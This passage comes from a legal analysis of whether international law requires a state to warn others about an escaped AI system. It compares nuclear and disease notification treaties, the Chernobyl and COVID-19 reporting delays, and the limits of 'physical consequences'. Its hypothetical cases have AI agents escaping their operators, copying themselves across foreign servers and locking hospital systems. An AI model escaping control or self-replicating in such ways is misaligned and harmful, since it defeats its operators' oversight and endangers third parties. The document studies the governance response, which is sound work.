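The International Law Commission found emergency clauses in several other treaties, including those on biological diversity and oil pollution. Canada and the United States agreed on one for the Great Lakes, and France and Switzerland agreed on one for Lake Geneva.

### The case for a customary duty

These treaties are the main evidence that the emergency duty is customary law. States with very different interests have accepted much the same obligation for lakes, rivers, seas and reactors. But under the United Nations conclusions on identifying custom, a rule's appearance in many treaties does not necessarily mean it is customary. The treaties alone cannot show whether states repeat a clause because they think it reflects a general duty or because they think they would have no duty without it.

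The International Court of Justice has supplied some of the missing evidence that these duties are binding. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the court confirmed that the duty to prevent environmental harm across borders is part of international law. It went further in 2015, in a dispute over a road Costa Rica had built along a border river. The court said that if an environmental assessment confirms a risk of significant transboundary harm, the state planning the activity must notify and consult the state at risk in good faith, where necessary to decide on preventive measures. It based this duty on due diligence, not on a treaty between the parties.

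The 2015 statement is about planned projects, but it also helps the case for an emergency duty. If a government must tell its neighbour about a road that might pollute a river next year, it would be strange if it could stay silent about poison that will reach the neighbour tonight. Warning is also less of a burden than prior notification, because the government does not have to delay a project while waiting for a reply. But this is an argument from logic, and establishing a customary rule takes evidence of what states do and what they believe the law requires.

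Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first member of the Commission to take charge of the topic, thought there was such evidence. In a 1983 report that Pemmaraju quotes, he acknowledged that some people saw no rule in the diversity of state practice, but replied that all of it pointed to one duty: a state must contain a danger that comes from its territory or is under its control, and should if possible agree with the affected states on how to do so. This is not quite a duty to tell other states about the danger, but a state can hardly agree on a response with states that don't know about it.

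Mario Oyarzábal, a current member of the Commission, also seems to regard the prevention articles as more than a proposal. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence* (2026), he refers to "the law already codified" in them, and to codify means to write down law that already exists. But he was speaking about the articles as a whole and did not discuss article 17.

### The reasons for doubt

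The prevention articles have not become a treaty in the twenty-five years since the Commission adopted them. This is only limited evidence that governments have chosen not to accept article 17, because the Commission's articles on state responsibility, also from 2001, are not a treaty either, and international courts regularly rely on them, often as custom. Courts have rarely tested the emergency duty in article 17, however.

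States have seldom made claims against a government that failed to warn them, which is a more serious problem for the customary duty. The Soviet Union told other countries nothing at first about the Chernobyl disaster in 1986, but no state brought a legal claim against it. Later that year, a fire at a Sandoz chemical warehouse in Switzerland polluted the Rhine. According to the International Law Commission, the Swiss government accepted responsibility for a lack of due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry. That admission is unusually good evidence of a duty to prevent accidents, but it did not concern the duty to warn about them.

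Under the United Nations conclusions, a failure to react can be evidence that states accept a practice as lawful, provided that they were in a position to react and the circumstances called for it. Chernobyl's neighbours were in a position to react, but a government may have many reasons not to sue, such as the expense, the wish to stay on good terms with a powerful state, or worry about its own reactors. After Chernobyl, governments quickly negotiated a treaty on early notification of nuclear accidents. They would probably not have done so if they had thought Soviet silence acceptable, but they might have relied openly on an existing duty if they had been confident that it was binding.

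The drafting history raises another difficulty. Quentin-Baxter believed in a duty to contain dangers, but his outline of the rules provided that failing to take one of the required steps, which included a duty to inform, would not in itself give other states "any right of action". Pemmaraju reports that Barboza proposed dropping this provision after criticism inside and outside the Commission, but made clear that an affected state could seek redress only if the failure led to harm. Other members, including James Crawford and Bruno Simma, both later judges of the International Court of Justice, wanted the duty of due diligence to be as specific as possible. Several governments, including Russia, Switzerland and Italy, thought the duty too abstract to define except for particular activities.

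The *Pulp Mills* judgment of 2010 shows that a state may face only light consequences for a failure to notify that causes no harm. Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on the river it shares with Argentina without informing Argentina as their treaty required. The International Court of Justice found that Uruguay had breached its procedural obligations but not its duty to protect the river, and it considered a declaration of the breach a sufficient remedy. In *Corfu Channel*, by contrast, Albania had to compensate Britain for the loss of a destroyer. If Britain's ships had missed the mines, Albania might have faced only a declaration. A government could therefore decide not to report an escaped AI system, in the hope that it will cause no harm.

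The evidence seems good enough to establish a fairly narrow customary duty. A state that knows of a sudden and serious physical danger coming from its territory must warn the states at risk. The treaties support this duty, the prevention rule would make little sense without it, and the International Court of Justice had already required a warning in *Corfu Channel*, where lives were at stake. The doubts are mainly about how far the duty extends and what happens when a state breaches it. For AI, the duty would cover a system that is about to cause an explosion or release poison across a border. It is much less certain that it covers a system that steals data or shuts down a bank, because nearly all the state practice concerns pollution, floods and nuclear reactors.

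### What the General Assembly has done since 2001

The Commission wrote the articles in the form of a framework convention, a general treaty that states can fill in with later agreements, and recommended that the General Assembly base a convention on them. In 2007 the Assembly annexed the articles to resolution 62/68 and commended them to the attention of governments, without prejudice to any future action. It returned to them every three years from 2010 to 2022 and each time put off deciding on a treaty.

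Delaying a treaty has some advantages for those who think the articles already reflect customary international law, because negotiators might weaken the articles and some states might never join. Delay also benefits governments that would rather not have the duties, since they can praise the text without taking on any obligation.

### The Commission's new work on due diligence

In 2025 the Commission began a separate project on due diligence in international law generally, and the General Assembly took note of it that December. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, notes that the Commission had already dealt with due diligence in specific contexts, most notably in the prevention articles. Commission member Penelope Ridings, a New Zealand barrister, leads the new project. Her proposal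 for it, *La diligence due en droit international* (Ridings 2024), traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the treatment of foreigners.

Her first report, dated 4 March 2026, is introductory. The International Law Commission (2026) discussed it at its latest session, which ended on 30 July, and issued its session report on 14 September. The project has not yet produced final rules, so it has not changed the duty to notify.

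It could still affect that duty, depending on how the Commission answers a question that Ridings raised in a lecture in February 2026. She asked whether the International Court of Justice has allowed for a general customary obligation not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or whether due diligence is only a standard for judging how well a state carries out some other obligation. A general obligation could cover harm that is neither environmental nor physical. Lawyers could then argue that a state cannot be diligent about a runaway AI system if it does not inform the victims.

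Oyarzábal urges caution about applying rules from environmental law to every field. He says environmental and climate law have produced the most detailed practice on due diligence, but the Commission must work out which parts belong to general international law and which are too closely tied to one field. He adds that the International Law Association, a body of international lawyers, gave up its study because it could not find a workable way to compare the fields. He suggests treating the no-harm rule as the broad foundation and the prevention principle as its version for environmental law. If the Commission did so, article 17 might remain an environmental rule, and a lawyer would have to derive a duty to warn about AI from the broader no-harm rule.

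## How do the nuclear and disease alarm treaties work?

Article 17 of the prevention articles requires a government to warn others quickly, but the government must decide for itself what counts as an emergency and whom to call. Two binding systems are much more exact. The Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the Chernobyl disaster, covers releases of radioactive material, and the International Health Regulations cover outbreaks of disease. The Regulations are the closer model for an AI system that copies itself, because a virus also spreads by making copies.

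Neither system is about AI, but both can apply to accidents caused by software. If an AI agent tampered with a reactor and caused a leak that threatened a neighbouring country, the Convention would require the reactor's government to give notice. The Regulations apply to disease whatever its origin or source.

### Sixty-eight hours at Chernobyl

Malone, in *The Chernobyl Accident*, dates the start of the accident to 1:23 a.m. on Saturday 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not warn its neighbours. By Sunday contaminated air had reached Sweden and radiation had begun to rise at some monitoring stations, but the Swedish authorities did not learn of it until Monday.

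The Swedish National Institute of Radiation Protection's *Chernobyl* (1986) gives an almost hourly account of that Monday. Monitors at the gate of the Forsmark nuclear plant sounded an alarm as workers left after crossing open ground. The plant declared an alert and evacuated non-essential staff, although no one had found anything abnormal in the reactor buildings. The institute heard about the readings at around 10 a.m. and convened its emergency team half an hour later. A research centre 200 kilometres down the coast then reported abnormal radiation, and Finland and Denmark confirmed that they had measured increases as well.

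Sweden's defence research institute joined in at 12.15. It ran a network of air filters to check that countries were obeying nuclear test bans, and the mixture of radioactive substances in the latest Stockholm sample showed that it came from a reactor accident. Weather records showed that the air had come from the western Soviet Union. By about 1 p.m. the institute had ruled out every Swedish reactor and listed five possible Soviet sites, including Chernobyl. Jensen and Lindhe recall in *Monitoring the fallout* that suspicion first fell on the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, which is much closer to Sweden.

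According to the Kyiv Post's *When Sweden Got Wind of an Apocalypse*, the Swedish embassy in Moscow told the Soviet authorities that a severe nuclear accident had probably occurred in the southwest of their country. They denied it, and did not confirm it when the Swedes tried again in the afternoon. Time magazine reported that the denials went on for six hours, until a newsreader on Moscow television read out a four-sentence statement at 9 p.m. that an accident had damaged a reactor at the Chernobyl power station. The statement left out when the accident had happened, how much radiation had escaped and where the cloud was heading. A White House spokesman told UPI (1986) that the United States had apparently received no notice through diplomatic channels. The Los Angeles Times (1986) put the delay between the accident and the announcement at 68 hours.

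An earlier warning would have been useful. Radioactive iodine and caesium pass from grass to cows to milk, so Sweden's main protective measure was to keep cattle indoors in the contaminated regions. Most dairy cows were still in their winter stalls, which helped. Forsmark could also have avoided evacuating staff over an accident in another country.

### Writing a treaty in four weeks

Hans Blix, director general of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the intergovernmental body for nuclear energy, went to Moscow in early May. According to the IAEA's *Summary Report on the Post-Accident Review Meeting on the Chernobyl Accident* (1986), the Soviet Union said on 9 May that it was willing to give the agency information about the accident. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the Soviet Union had agreed to send radiation readings from a station about 40 miles from Chernobyl and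 six posts along its western border, and that Blix had promised to pass them to the agency's members immediately. The treaty later gave the IAEA a similar role in passing on information.

On 21 May the IAEA's board asked for a draft. Experts from 62 states met in Vienna on 21 July and agreed on the text on 15 August. The IAEA's *Measures to Strengthen International Co-operation in Nuclear Safety and Radiological Protection* (1986) includes a meeting record of their disagreements. The IAEA's General Conference adopted the Convention on 26 September, along with a companion treaty on emergency assistance. The United States, the Soviet Union and 48 other countries signed at once, according to the Los Angeles Times' *2 Pacts Approved to Handle Nuclear Accidents* (1986). The Convention was able to enter into force on 27 October because it needed the consent of only three states.

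### What the Convention requires

The *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) sets three conditions in article 1 for when it applies. The accident must involve a listed facility or activity, such as any nuclear reactor "wherever located", fuel plants, waste stores, the transport of nuclear fuel, or radioisotopes that power objects in space. Radioactive material must have escaped or be likely to escape. The release must also have crossed a border, or be capable of doing so, in a way that could be of "radiological safety significance" for another state. Private operators are covered if they are under the state's jurisdiction or control. A government may therefore have to warn other states about an accident at a company's plant before any radiation has left the building.

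Article 2 of the Convention divides the warning into two stages. The state must first notify "forthwith" the IAEA and the states that are or may be physically affected. This notice contains only the nature and time of the accident and, where appropriate, its exact location. The state must then "promptly" send any further information that could help those states limit the consequences. It can contact them directly or through the IAEA. The Convention sets no deadline in hours, but the first message is so short that a government has little excuse for delaying it while engineers investigate.

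Under Article 5, the second message must include the facility involved, the cause, the expected course of the accident, the make-up and quantity of the release, the weather, any monitoring results and the protective measures the state has taken or planned. The state has to supply only the data it has at the time, and may mark them as confidential. But it must give the "assumed or established cause", so it cannot wait for an inquiry to confirm a suspected cause before reporting it. It must also send updates at appropriate intervals, including when the emergency is likely to end.

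For an AI agent, the first message might give only the system's name, its operator and the time of the escape, and the second might describe the system's methods. The weather data have no obvious counterpart, but a list of the online services the agent has been contacting might also help predict where it will go next.

Under article 4, the IAEA must immediately pass the first notice to the Convention's parties, its own members and any other state that may be physically affected. A government that cannot tell which way the wind will turn can therefore warn them all with one call. Article 7 requires each state to name the authority that sends and receives warnings and a continuously available contact point. The IAEA maintains and distributes an up-to-date list of these authorities and contact points.

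Under article 6, a state that is providing information must respond promptly, as far as is reasonably practicable, when an affected state requests more information or consultations. Read literally, this duty applies only to a state that has already begun providing information. A government that denied that an accident had happened, as the Soviet Union did when the Swedish embassy asked, would breach article 2 if the accident triggered the duty to notify, but article 6 would not give the embassy a separate right to an answer. The Convention also does not allow the IAEA to inspect the site.

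States can take a dispute to arbitration or the International Court of Justice if they have not settled it within a year. They can also opt out of both procedures, as North Korea did when it signed.

Two useful proposals were left out of the Convention. Argentina's expert complained that the draft had lost an article requiring affected states to report their own radiation measurements, which would have helped everyone track the radioactive cloud. An AI treaty would need such a rule even more, because the victims' computers may hold the only traces of an agent that its operator has lost. Iran's expert wanted the Convention to mention that states might agree to plan for emergencies in advance, but withdrew the proposal after the United States opposed it.

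### Who decides whether an accident is significant

The Convention does not define "radiological safety significance", and the state where the accident happens is the first to judge whether the accident has it. In the IAEA record, the Swiss expert warned that countries would interpret the phrase very differently, as European governments had done with the existing radiation limits after Chernobyl. He asked the IAEA to work out a uniform definition with the World Health Organization (WHO). Italy's expert objected that the Convention covered only accidents that were both cross-border and significant in the opinion of the government that might prefer to keep quiet, and he refused to join the consensus on its scope.

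Austria, Italy and Switzerland proposed a simpler trigger, under which a state would also have to notify others of any accidental release that led it to take emergency measures to protect its own population. Soviet authorities evacuated the town of Pripyat, next to the Chernobyl plant, on the afternoon of 27 April. Under this proposal, they would have had to notify other states more than a day before Moscow's announcement, even if they believed the wind would not carry the radiation abroad. In September, the Dutch government similarly called on states to report every accident that led to an emergency response outside the facility. The conference referred that suggestion to the IAEA's board for later discussion.

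The proposal would also suit AI. A company that has just disconnected its data centre or changed every password cannot easily claim that it saw no emergency. A government can check whether the company took those steps much more easily than it can check whether officials thought that an agent might have "significant" effects abroad. However, a company might delay the emergency measures to avoid triggering the report.

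Nuclear weapons nearly prevented an agreement because many governments wanted the Convention to cover accidents with them. The United States expert cited national security and said that the hazard to public health was too small to justify detailed obligations. India's expert replied that if such accidents were so unlikely, the nuclear powers would have virtually nothing to report. The compromise was article 3, under which states "may" notify others of accidents outside article 1. The five recognised nuclear powers, China, France, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, then pledged to do so. When Egypt ratified the Convention, it declared that it read articles 1 and 2 in the light of those pledges, according to the IAEA's list of reservations.

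Despite the exemption, the duty covers military reactors. The Swiss expert welcomed this as the first multilateral coverage of military nuclear facilities. Governments negotiating over AI could similarly accept a duty to report a military system that has escaped, even if they refused any duty to report on autonomous weapons.

### Fukushima and the ruthenium cloud

The most serious test of the Convention came on 11 March 2011, when an earthquake and tsunami cut off power to the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Japan informed the IAEA the same day, so the basic alarm worked, but the information that followed was less satisfactory. Within days the agency's director general, Yukiya Amano, publicly asked for fuller and more timely reports and travelled to Tokyo to get them.

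In early April the plant's operator began to pump about 10,000 tonnes of slightly radioactive water into the sea to make room for far more contaminated water. South Korea complained that it had received no warning. The Japanese government later admitted that it had not kept neighbouring countries sufficiently informed. But it could have argued that the Convention did not strictly require a notice, because such weak contamination would have no "radiological safety significance" in Korea. South Korea would have found it hard to disprove this without the data.

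During the 2011 Fukushima accident, the IAEA mostly passed on what Japan told it, but many governments wanted the agency's own assessment of how the accident might develop. In September 2011, its members endorsed an action plan that gave it the task of analysing information in an emergency and forecasting possible scenarios. A state that receives an unfamiliar technical warning may need this analysis as much as the warning itself. For example, a small country told that an unknown AI agent is exploiting a certain program may have nobody who can judge what the agent will do next.

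From late September 2017, monitoring stations across much of Europe detected ruthenium-106, a radioactive substance that arises in nuclear fuel. No government had warned of a release, and when the IAEA asked governments for their measurements and for any event that might explain them, none reported such an event. France's radiation protection institute calculated that the release had most probably occurred between the Volga and the Urals. Suspicion fell on Mayak, a Russian complex that reprocesses nuclear fuel. Russia's state nuclear company denied that there had been an accident, but Russia's weather service confirmed that it had measured unusually high ruthenium levels in the southern Urals.

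Nobody has admitted to the release. The French institute thought that an accident of that size in France would have required measures to protect people nearby, but the levels that reached western Europe were harmless. If the levels were harmless everywhere outside the country where the release happened, the Convention did not require a notice. Under the Austrian, Italian and Swiss proposal, the duty to give notice would depend on whether the authorities near the source had taken any protective measures.

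The ruthenium case also shows how much the Convention relies on independent detection. Radioactive substances have physical signatures, and the wind can be traced backwards. Other countries could therefore estimate where the cloud had come from without Russia's help, but they could not make anyone explain it.

### Whether the Soviet Union already had a duty to warn

Governments rarely agree on a treaty in four weeks. They may have done so here because they were writing down a duty they already accepted. Many Western governments were indignant about the Soviet delay, and the Soviet Union did not claim a right to stay silent. Boris Shcherbina, the deputy premier who led its delegation, blamed the delay on a failure to understand the scale of the accident and to realise that the contamination would cross the border. His excuse fits fairly well with the International Court of Justice's reasoning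 in its *Nicaragua* judgment that a state which excuses its conduct, instead of denying the rule, tends to confirm the rule.

But several people at the talks spoke as though the duty were new. Sweden had more reason than most to believe that the Soviet Union had broken an existing rule, yet its expert said that states joining the Convention would accept binding obligations of a type that had "not previously existed in the multilateral field". This does not rule out earlier duties under customary law or agreements between two countries, though he did not mention any. The Soviet Union had helped to draft the guidelines on reporting accidents that the IAEA published in 1984. When reporters asked Blix what difference the Convention would have made at Chernobyl, he said "there is a difference between guidelines and an obligation".

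The compromise on weapons is stronger evidence against a broad duty. If states had believed that customary law required them to warn of every serious danger, they would have had no reason to make warnings about weapons voluntary. The United States expert described his government's willingness to give such warnings as national policy, which is not evidence of *opinio juris*.

States had a commercial reason to conclude the nuclear treaties quickly. Most delegations regarded nuclear energy as essential to modern economies, and they told the conference that the treaties would help restore public confidence in it. Italy's expert said that his government would struggle to keep developing nuclear power without public support. A government could want the treaties for this reason whether or not it thought the Soviet Union had broken the law. The record suggests that governments in 1986 thought silence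 about a reactor accident was wrong, but had not agreed that it was unlawful. An AI disaster might produce a treaty just as quickly if AI companies needed one to win back their customers.

### How the disease rules work

The International Health Regulations bind 197 states. The WHO's member states adopt the rules, which, unlike most treaties, take effect for every member that does not object by a deadline. The present version dates from 2005, after the 2003 SARS outbreak showed that the older rules were obsolete.

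A damaged reactor stays where it is, but each country that a virus reaches becomes a new source of infection for others, a difference that matters for AI. A list of states affected by an outbreak would soon be out of date, so under article 6 a government sends its warning to the WHO instead of trying to work out which states are at risk. Each government has an office, called its focal point, that the WHO can reach at any time.

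The Regulations use a flow chart, the decision instrument in Annex 2, instead of the vague word "significant". A government must always report four diseases: smallpox, polio caused by wild poliovirus, SARS, and human influenza caused by a new subtype. For other events that might be of international concern, including those with an unknown cause, officials answer four questions.

- Is the impact on public health serious?
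- Is the event unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread to other countries?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

If the answer to any two of these questions is yes, the government must notify the WHO. Suppose doctors find a dozen cases of severe pneumonia and cannot identify the cause. The event is serious and unusual, so the government must report it even if nobody knows whether the illness spreads between people.

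A similar test would be possible for AI. Suppose an agent has left its operator's network by a method engineers have not seen before and is copying itself to rented servers. It has done no damage yet, so the answer to the question about serious impact might be no. But the event is unusual and likely to spread abroad, so the government would have to report it. Officials would still need judgment to answer the questions, but they could not dismiss the event because there were no victims yet.

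The 24-hour deadline runs from the government's assessment, not from the first case. Annex 1 expects national authorities to be able to assess reports of urgent events within 48 hours. Together, these periods allow up to 72 hours after a report reaches the national authorities, slightly longer than the Soviet Union's delay over Chernobyl. A virus may infect few people in that time, but an AI agent could copy itself to many machines, so a warning system for AI would need a shorter deadline or a preliminary notice before the assessment. Article 8 of the Regulations provides something close to a preliminary notice, since a government that lacks enough information to complete the flow chart should keep the WHO advised in the meantime.

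The government must include in its notice any health measures it has taken. It must then keep sending accurate and detailed information, including, where possible, laboratory results, the source of the risk and the number of cases and deaths.

Even if a government does not report an outbreak, article 9 lets the WHO use reports from other sources, such as doctors or newspapers. The WHO must first ask the government to verify them. Article 10 gives the government 24 hours to reply and provide the information it has, whereas the 1986 Convention does not guarantee a reply.

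Article 9 also covers risks that a government finds outside its own territory. As far as practicable, the government must tell the WHO within 24 hours of getting evidence that infected people, disease-carrying animals or contaminated goods have carried the risk across a border. In January 2020 Thailand reported a case of the new coronavirus in a traveller from Wuhan, the first confirmed outside China. Dasgupta and Gupta regard a general duty to warn of dangers that started elsewhere as only an emerging norm. Article 9 creates a limited duty of this kind for disease, much as the Law of the Sea Convention does for marine pollution, and an AI treaty could copy Article 9.

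The WHO usually has to keep a government's disease report from other states until it has declared an international emergency, confirmed that the disease is spreading between countries, or found evidence that control measures are unlikely to work. This delay may encourage governments to report early, because they know that other countries will not immediately close their borders over a first suspicion. The IAEA, by contrast, has to forward a nuclear notice at once. The nuclear rule seems better for an AI agent that can reach a new country in seconds.

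### How China reported COVID-19

On 31 December 2019 the WHO's office in China found a public statement by health authorities in Wuhan about a cluster of pneumonia cases. The next day the WHO asked the Chinese government for information under the verification procedure. China supplied it on 3 January, after the 24-hour limit had passed. The WHO alerted other governments on 5 January through its restricted information system, but did not declare an international emergency until 30 January.

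The committee that reviewed the Regulations reported in May 2021. It mainly blamed governments' failure to apply the rules, especially those on preparedness, rather than the design of the rules. It also recognised that governments hesitate to report an outbreak when they expect travel and trade restrictions in return. A separate panel, led by Helen Clark and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, the former leaders of New Zealand and Liberia, criticised the procedures more harshly. It thought the WHO could have declared the emergency at least a week earlier, and recommended that the WHO be able to publish information about dangerous outbreaks immediately, without the affected government's approval.

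Because the Regulations set a 24-hour limit, anyone can see that China's answer in early January came late, which would be much harder to show under a duty to reply "promptly". The delay therefore does not in itself show that such a limit is useless. But the WHO could not punish the delay, or send inspectors without China's consent, and a state that misses the deadline mainly risks embarrassment.

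Governments would have the same fear of being punished for honesty under an AI warning system. If a government reported an escaped agent, other countries might block its companies' services, or foreign customers might move to a competitor. States would have to consider how to protect a government that reports early, as well as how to criticise one that reports late.

### The amendments in force since 2025

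Governments submitted more than 300 proposals to change the Regulations after the pandemic. They adopted a much shorter set on 1 June 2024, the last day of the WHO's annual assembly, after talks that nearly collapsed. The amendments entered into force on 19 September 2025. The European Commission's *Annex to the Proposal for a Council Decision* (2024) prints the new wording beside the old.

The best-known change is a higher level of alert, the "pandemic emergency". It applies to a communicable disease that, among other things, is spreading widely in several countries, or is at high risk of doing so, and is overwhelming their health systems or threatening to. Each state must also name a national authority to coordinate how it applies the Regulations. The old focal points were responsible for communicating with the WHO, but many countries had no single body that could make other ministries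 act. A government setting up an AI contact point could have the same problem if the official on duty has no authority to demand records from a developer.

Other amendments changed "may" to "should", which is stronger but still weaker than "shall". A government that lacks the information to complete the flow chart now "should" keep the WHO advised. If a state declines the WHO's offer to help assess a serious outbreak, the WHO now "should" share what it knows with other states, though it must take the government's views into account.

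Governments rejected a proposal for an "early action alert" that the WHO could have issued before an event became an international emergency. They also created a committee to help states apply the International Health Regulations but gave it no power to enforce them. Compliance with the reporting duty therefore still depends mostly on the government that has to report.

Eleven states rejected the amendments, and the older text still applies to them. Seven of them said they needed their parliaments' approval first. The United States was among the others, although it had proposed the package that began the revision. If AI rules used the same procedure, a country with leading developers could reject a change and stay under the old rules while other countries moved to the new ones.

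### What an AI warning system lacks

The two systems compare as follows.

| Feature | Early Notification Convention | International Health Regulations |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An accident at a listed facility or activity, with an actual or likely release that may cross a border and could matter for another state's radiological safety | One of four named diseases, or an event for which the answer to at least two of the Annex 2 questions is yes |
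| Deadline | "Forthwith" for the first notice and "promptly" for details | 24 hours after assessment |
| Recipient | States that are or may be physically affected, and the IAEA, which forwards the notice at once | The WHO, which can inform other states at once only in certain conditions |
| Content | Nature, time and place, then the assumed or established cause, the release, the forecast and protective measures | Available health information, such as laboratory results, cases, deaths and measures taken |
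| Verification | No procedure for unofficial reports, though a state that is providing information must answer questions where practicable | The WHO asks the government to verify unofficial reports, and the government has 24 hours to reply |

AI has no worldwide treaty with any of these features. The incident channel that the United States announced with China in September 2026 connects only two governments. Some of the missing parts would be fairly easy to add. Many countries already have teams that exchange warnings about computer attacks, and governments could have them keep a list of AI contacts up to date. Sending a short first notice, with details to follow, would not require any new technology.

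Governments would find it harder to agree on a trigger, because they would have to decide how far an agent must stray from its instructions before they report it. No equivalent of the IAEA or the WHO has a mandate to receive a report about an escaped AI system, question the government concerned and warn everyone else. Creating one might take years, although an existing organisation could take on the task if governments agreed.

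Detection may be the largest gap. Sweden identified a reactor accident within about three hours of the first report because it had decades earlier built an air-monitoring network for a different purpose. An AI agent working through stolen accounts can look like a human intruder, and the servers it uses may be in a country with no connection to its developer. AI developers, cloud companies and security firms hold much of the evidence in their private records. A rule letting an international body act on unofficial reports would be of little use unless those firms could pass on what they saw and governments had a duty to answer the body's questions about it.

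## Do the duties cover harm done through computer networks?

The prevention articles cover only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", but an AI agent that breaks into a foreign network may do a great deal of harm without physically damaging anything. If the articles do not cover that harm, an affected state has to rely on other rules, and governments disagree about how far those rules apply to computers.

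### What "physical consequences" leaves out

The International Law Commission added the phrase to keep its project manageable. It wanted the prevention articles to exclude harm from monetary, social and economic policies, such as factory closures abroad after a large country's central bank raises interest rates. The Commission did not mention computers in its reasons.

The Commission then defined the physical link quite strictly. The activity itself must have a physical quality, and the consequences must flow from that quality. Its example is a stockpile of weapons. The articles can cover the risk of an accidental explosion, because the stored materials are explosive, but not an army's later use of the weapons against a neighbour, because that is not a consequence of storing them.

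A draft of the commentary that the International Law Commission (2001) circulated that June was stricter. It required the harm to arise "in response to a natural law" and not from "an intervening policy decision". The final version omits both phrases, which makes it easier to apply the articles to software, since a break-in by an AI agent is hard to describe as the working of a natural law. But the Commission still required the activity to have a physical quality.

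### Three AI incidents

Suppose an agent escapes from a company's test and reads the contracts and customer records on a foreign firm's server, without changing anything. Any harm comes from what somebody might do with the information, so the incident is outside the articles on almost any reading. The harm may not be "significant" either, because the Commission requires a real detriment, measurable by objective standards. If the operator deletes everything the agent collected, the firm may have no measurable loss. The incident would be more serious if the agent had collected a million patients' medical files, or passwords that might let someone shut down a power station.

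The Commission accepted that views of what is significant change over time, as people come to value things they once ignored. Copying a database may well be considered more significant now than it was in 2001.

Suppose the agent locks a hospital's computers. Surgeons cancel operations, ambulances drive to a hospital further away, and patients die. The harm is plainly significant and its effects are physical, but there is doubt about its source. A lawyer would have to show that the deaths resulted from a physical quality of running an AI model in a data centre, as deaths from an exploding arms depot result from a physical quality of the depot. If the agent only took down the hospital's appointments page for an hour, the harm would not be significant, so its source would not matter.

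An agent might also copy itself to two hundred servers in four countries and then do nothing visible. The copies would use some electricity and storage, which is detectable but hardly significant. The owners may have to wipe and rebuild the machines, which would be a measurable loss to industry if it cost millions. The greater worry is what the copies will do next. Article 2 covers a low probability of disaster, so if the copies could reach a power grid, the incident would not fall below the threshold just because they had done no damage yet. If they could only send junk email, the incident probably would fall below it.

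### Reading "physical consequences" more widely

A lawyer who wanted to bring the hospital within the articles could argue as follows.

1. The Commission adopted the phrase to exclude economic policy, so the phrase should exclude no more than that purpose requires.
2. An AI system runs on machines, and its commands travel along cables and change what other machines do. A physical link therefore connects the activity with its effects abroad.
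3. The articles define harm to include harm to persons, and patients who cannot get treatment suffer such harm.
4. The agent therefore harms the patients through physical consequences.

Step 2 is too broad. Banks also move money by computer, so a currency crisis spreads through networks too, and the duties would then cover the monetary policies that the Commission meant to exclude. The lawyer could limit the argument to incidents in which machines abroad stop working and people or property are harmed directly. That would include the hospital, but not the customer records.

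The weapons example helps somewhat, because somebody has to decide to fire a stockpiled weapon, whereas an uncontrolled AI agent could attack a hospital without anybody deciding that it should. If engineers know that agents of a certain kind sometimes escape and break into other systems, an escape looks more like an accidental explosion than a decision to go to war. A sceptic would reply that an agent's tendency to escape is not comparable to the chemical property that makes explosives dangerous.

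Alternatively, the customary no-harm rule may be wider than the prevention articles. In *Duties Owed*, a 2017 article on state-sponsored cyber attacks, Walton counts intangible damage as harm and requires a close causal link, though not necessarily a physical one. Coco and Dias also argue that the rule covers some non-physical harm. They cite revenue lost when states draw a boundary, anxiety about possible nuclear damage, and the cost of relocating people. They also cite a treaty that requires states to stop electrical equipment on their territory from disrupting other countries' telecommunications, and a 1936 treaty that restricts broadcasts that incite war.

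These examples give only modest support. The example of anxiety about radiation suggests that non-physical harm can count in law when its cause is physical, but it does not settle whether such harm counts when software causes it. The telecommunications treaty is a better precedent because interference can ruin a signal without breaking anything, but states agreed to that rule specifically. Coco and Dias also quote Quentin-Baxter, who led the Commission's early work and denied any intention to confine it to ecology. But he was speaking of "activities involving the physical uses of territory", so his remark supports extending the rule beyond the environment but not beyond the physical world.

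### Using the Corfu Channel principle

The Corfu Channel principle does not require physical harm. On the broad reading of the judgment, the state of origin must give a warning if it knows of an AI agent's intrusion, the intrusion is contrary to a right of the state where the computers are, and a warning could limit the damage.

The most vulnerable premise is that the intrusion violates a right of the other state. States have a right to be free from foreign intervention, for example, but copying a retailer's customer list does not obviously violate any right of the state. The question is difficult even when a government is behind the attack, as Walton's main example shows. In 2014 hackers whom the United States linked to North Korea leaked thousands of confidential documents from Sony Pictures and destroyed about 3,000 computers and 800 servers. Walton found that, on the traditional view,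 North Korea seemed to have broken no international law, because the attack fell short of both a use of force and an unlawful intervention. Quiet copying by a program that nobody is directing is even harder to classify than deliberate destruction by a state.

Coco and Dias would partly avoid this difficulty by counting the rights of a state's people as well. They say the firm Cambridge Analytica violated the privacy of individuals abroad when it used data-mining software to extract confidential information about them. By the same reasoning, an agent that reads a foreign clinic's records might trigger the Corfu Channel principle. But few governments seem ready to accept such a wide principle, which would require a state to act on every invasion of a foreigner's privacy that it knew was coming from its territory.

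### The duty to protect life

Human-rights law protects people from threats to their lives, including threats that come through computer networks. According to Coco and Dias, states must protect people within their jurisdiction from foreseeable violations of their rights by others, including companies, and a risk of harm can be enough to trigger the duty. They add that a government cannot excuse itself by saying that AI is unpredictable, because it already knows this. If a government learns that an escaped agent is shutting down hospitals, it must do what it reasonably can for the patients, including simple steps such as making a telephone call.

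The obvious objection is that the patients are in another country. Coco and Dias say that a state "arguably" owes human-rights duties to people abroad if it has functional control over whether they enjoy the right in question. But they are discussing a state's own use of AI. They describe the duty to protect people from companies and other third parties as owed to individuals within the state's jurisdiction.

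If only one government knew how to stop the agent, it would have some control over whether the patients lived. But if that were enough for jurisdiction, a government that held the only stock of a rare medicine would have jurisdiction over everyone in the world who needed it. The duty is also owed to the patients, not to their government, so a state might satisfy it by calling the hospital directly.

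Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* that international law already obliges states to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They observe that scientists disagree about how likely this is, but that most accept the risk is not zero. Under the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law, states should not put off action against serious and irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They conclude that the right to life, read together with this principle, requires states to act before the harm occurs.

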